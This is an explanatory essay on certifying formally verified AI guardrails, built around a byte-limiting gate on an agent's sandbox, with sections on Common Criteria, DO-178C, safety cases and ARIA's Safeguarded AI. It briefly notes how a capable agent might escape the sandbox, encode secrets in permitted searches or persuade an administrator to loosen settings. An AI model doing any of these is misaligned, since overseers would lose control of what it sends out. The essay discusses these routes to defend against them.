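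The standard has seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means a more thorough examination, but not necessarily a more secure product. At EAL6 the vendor must supply a formal model of the security policy. EAL7 adds formal descriptions of the product's functions and high-level design, with a proof that the two correspond.

Even EAL7 does not require a proof about the source code. A gate could have a proved design and still contain the wrap-around bug in its C code, if the laboratory's review and tests missed it. The seL4 proofs go further than EAL7 in this respect. But they would not be enough for the certificate, because the laboratory also tries to attack the product and examines how the vendor develops and delivers it.

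Few products have reached EAL7. Several are data diodes, which have a single, simple purpose. France's cybersecurity agency has also certified a small kernel called ProvenCore at this level. The byte-counting gate is simple enough to be a plausible candidate. But an EAL7 certificate may count for less abroad, because the international Common Criteria agreement generally requires countries to recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL2.

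### Aircraft software

Aviation regulators approve aircraft and equipment, never software on its own. For the software inside, they accept compliance with a guidance document called DO-178C. If a software failure could be catastrophic, the developer has to meet 71 objectives, many of which concern testing. One of them requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can affect the decision's outcome.

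That sounds demanding, but three calls to the original gate, each starting from a total of zero, would achieve it:

```
delete_file,       1 byte     refused
read_file,       100 bytes    allowed
search,       10,001 bytes    refused
```

These calls exercise every condition in the function without revealing the wrap-around bug. DO-178C also requires tests with abnormal values, which might find it.

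The DO-333 supplement lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. They must justify every assumption and show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true. If proofs replace tests, developers must also check that the requirements are complete. For the gate, that check should expose a specification that omits the update to the running total.

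A proof about source code counts towards certifying the machine code only if the developer shows that compilation preserves the proved property. CompCert's theorem is evidence of this kind. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because a proof only assumes that the processor works as described.

Airbus used proofs this way before DO-333 existed. For part of the A380's software, Airbus engineers replaced tests of individual functions with proofs from Caveat, a verification tool for C.

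### CompCert in a nuclear power station

The German manufacturer MTU Friedrichshafen makes diesel engines for emergency generators in nuclear power stations. Its engineers switched to CompCert to compile the engines' control software and used the compiler's correctness proof as evidence for approval under IEC 60880, a standard for the most critical software in such plants.

MTU and AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, described the case in 2018. CompCert's theorem does not cover the whole compiler, so the engineers tested the remaining parts separately. They also used another tool to compare the finished program with CompCert's assembly code, which would reveal errors introduced by the assembler or linker. The approval therefore rested on both the proof and separate evidence for what it did not cover, and a certificate for a gate would need the same combination.

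### A safety case for the gate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply the traditional principles of such arguments to AI. Those principles require a nearly complete understanding of critical components, which is infeasible for a learned model, so Bloomfield and Rushby favour guarding the model with simpler components that engineers can understand.

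*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one kind of evidence in a safety case. An assessor should ask whether the proofs are sound, whether the tools are qualified, and whether the verified model matches the real system. The assessor should also be able to trace each assumption to its evidence.

For the running example, the top claim could be that an agent on a particular server can send out at most 10,000 bytes per session. The theorem supports the first row below, and the other rows connect it to the server:

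| Part of the claim | Possible evidence | What would require new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The gate's machine code enforces the rule | the theorem, accepted by two independent proof checkers | a new binary or a new rule |
| The server runs that binary | a fingerprint of the loaded program, signed by a security chip | reinstallation |
| The processor matches its model | comparison tests on the same type of chip, error-correcting memory | a new type of processor |
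| The agent has no other way out | analysis of the sandbox's configuration, inspection of cables, attempted break-outs | any change to the sandbox or network |
| The tool runner sends only what the gate approved | a proof or code review, and a separate byte counter on the connection | a new tool or tool runner |
| 10,000 bytes is an acceptable limit | a decision by someone who knows what data the agent can read | access to more sensitive data |

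The last row depends on judgement. If the agent can read encryption keys, no assessor should accept 10,000 bytes.

A rough calculation shows how much the proof contributes. The chance that the top claim is false is at most the sum of the chances that each row is false, whether or not the errors are independent. Suppose reviewers estimate a 2 percent chance of a serious bug in an unproved gate and 5 percent for all the other rows together, which puts the limit at 7 percent. If a proof reduces the gate's figure to 0.01 percent, the limit falls to 5.01 percent. Better evidence about the network would then lower the limit far more than a second proof about the gate.

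The proof also makes the remaining doubts easier to find, since the theorem holds only under stated conditions. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that such limits make formal evidence meaningful, and that AI can help produce this evidence as long as other people can inspect it independently. An assessor should therefore rerun the proof checker instead of relying on an AI model's report that the proof succeeded.

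### Updates

A Common Criteria certificate applies to a particular version of a product. If the vendor releases a security fix, customers may have to choose between the certified version and the safer one until the agency has dealt with the change. This would be a serious problem for agent software that changes every week.

Machine-checked proofs could automate part of this process. The vendor's release system could run the proof checker on each new binary and block any without a valid proof. Someone would still have to find the new proof. Hickey recalls that when people wrote the proofs, a change in requirements meant redoing much of the work. He now argues that AI has made verification economical, and even essential for using AI-written code at scale.

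Replacing the model requires no new proof, because the theorem already covers every output. Developers do have to repeat evaluations of a model's behaviour for each new model. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof, based on Gödel's reasoning, that supports securing AI systems through continuous monitoring and updating. Most rows of the gate's safety case would also need continuous monitoring.

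### Trusting someone else's proof

A supplier could prove a theorem about one binary and install another. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann lists this among the problems to solve before a regulator can rely on a supplier's proof. People who did not produce the proof need good reason to believe that it is about the installed system.

The signed fingerprint in the table addresses part of this problem. The theorem's statement includes the gate's exact bytes, so an assessor can compute their fingerprint. When the server starts, its security chip computes the fingerprint of the program it loads and signs the result. If the two fingerprints match and the chip is trustworthy, the server loaded the verified gate. The comparison does not show whether the agent has another route to the network.

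The assessor's independence matters too. Safety claims about AI systems still rest on assessments by the developers or by vendors they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Under the Common Criteria, a product's vendor also chooses the laboratory, but a national agency reviews the laboratory's work. Independence matters least for the theorem, because anyone with the files can rerun the checker, and much more for the inspection of cables and the attempted break-outs.

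### Stronger models

Moon and Varshney claim that their guarantee does not weaken as models improve. This is correct for the theorem, which covers every sequence of actions.

But the evidence for the assumptions can weaken as models improve. Suppose testers used a 2025 model to look for ways out of the sandbox and it found none. A model that is much better at finding security flaws might still find one. It may also be better at encoding a secret in permitted searches or persuading an administrator to change the settings. A certifier could accept the theorem indefinitely but require new break-out tests whenever a substantially stronger model is installed.

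### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend such guarantees from software to the physical world. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of approaches called Guaranteed Safe AI. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the co-authors, describes its three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks each output against both. Developers would have to demonstrate safety before deploying systems above some threshold of risk or capability.

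The byte-counting gate is a very small example, with a world model that contains a processor and a stream of bytes. A controller for a power grid would need a world model that includes weather, demand and ageing equipment.

The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. A proof could establish that the chance of a component exceeding 15°C is at most 1 percent. A weaker proof shows only that a calculation would approach a valid bound if it ran long enough. The system can also limit a guarantee to a short period and switch to a safe mode if it cannot verify a guarantee for the next period, much as the car's monitor keeps braking available.

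Some advocates have made much stronger claims. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, claims that provably safe systems could counteract every risk in a survey of catastrophic AI risks, including bioterrorism, automated warfare and AI systems that seek power.

### Dickson's critique

Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that guarantees about the physical world can only cover "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of it." He adds that a proof would need detailed data about the world's initial state. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that the lander's software would run correctly, but no proof that the lander would touch down safely or that a transistor would not fail.

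The co-author accepts in reply that a model is never the same as the world, but argues that it doesn't need to be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. If the model allows for everything that could really happen, even if it also allows for some things that couldn't, a proof of safety in the model also applies to the world. Monitors and backup controllers like those used for vehicles can add protection if the model is wrong.

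Dickson also suggests that proving a piece of DNA harmless could require simulating entire human bodies, with some 36 trillion cells each, for years. Omohundro replied that simulation is only one way to prove something about a physical system, and gave the example of a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. If x is the weight's distance from its resting point, v its speed, m its mass and k the stiffness of the spring, then:

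```
equation of motion:    m·x″ = −k·x
energy:                E = m·v²/2 + k·x²/2
rate of change of E:   v·(m·x″ + k·x) = 0
therefore, always:     |x| ≤ √(2E/k)
```

For k = 200 newtons per metre and an energy of at most 1 joule, the weight never moves more than 10 cm from its resting point. The proof covers all future time without simulation and requires only an upper limit on the energy, not the exact starting position. But the equation describes a spring that never breaks. Dickson's central point still holds, because someone has to establish that the equation fits the actual spring.

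A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that he had attacked a straw man, because the proposal he criticised was to check narrower questions, such as whether someone is using a DNA synthesis machine to make something harmful. The objection is fair, but the narrower check still needs a definition of "harmful". A list of known dangerous sequences is easy to specify but would miss new ones.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about which harms people can describe well enough for a proof. Dickson's argument is a weak objection to a theorem about the gate's machine code, because a processor comes with a precise description that engineers can test. It is a much stronger objection to a claim that no output of an AI system will ever help anyone make a virus. The gate's safety case still depends on assumptions about the physical world, though they are modest by comparison.

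In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds considers verification an important part of the portfolio of safety methods but warns against claiming too much for it. He also doubts that restricting AI to answering questions would be a stable solution, because users can turn a question-answering tool into an agent with a simple loop that carries out its suggestions. A gate can control such a loop only if the person who writes the loop includes it.

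### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest test of these ideas, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work behind verified "gatekeepers". ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind such gatekeepers.

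The agency has since given up on that timetable. Ammann, who now directs the programme, explained in May 2026 that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that the programme had relied on the possibility that high-risk models would not become openly available, which proved false. These reasons limit what a certificate can achieve, since it cannot protect anyone from a model that other people run without a gatekeeper, but none of them is a technical failure of gatekeepers.

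ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools that AI agents can use to produce proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier US military research programme, HACMS, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. In one exercise, the attackers started with full control of a Linux virtual machine on the helicopter's computer and could not break out of it.

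ARIA's 2026 funding call follows the same pattern. Some teams build and verify security-critical components, and others try to break them. This seems a sensible model for certification because attackers can test the assumptions a proof depends on.

### How much to verify

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, called in 2026 for very ambitious verification projects. Cost used to be the obvious objection. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, writes that verification used to be too expensive for almost everyone, and presents Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries as a sign of change. Those results support Irving's optimism about the labour of writing proofs, but offer less support for verifying properties that nobody has yet managed to state.

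In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, other researchers rank formal verification of security properties only ninth in importance. They expect AI coding agents to make verification practical for many more components, but accept that it cannot remove every risk.

Keystone, a project under ARIA's call, will test this expectation on the software that serves language models to users. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the project, a collaboration with researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland that aims to build this software with machine-checked guarantees. A failure in the software could expose one customer's data to another whose requests run on the same GPU. If Keystone succeeds, a certificate could cite a theorem about keeping those customers separate, although the driver and the GPU would probably still need separate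 evidence.
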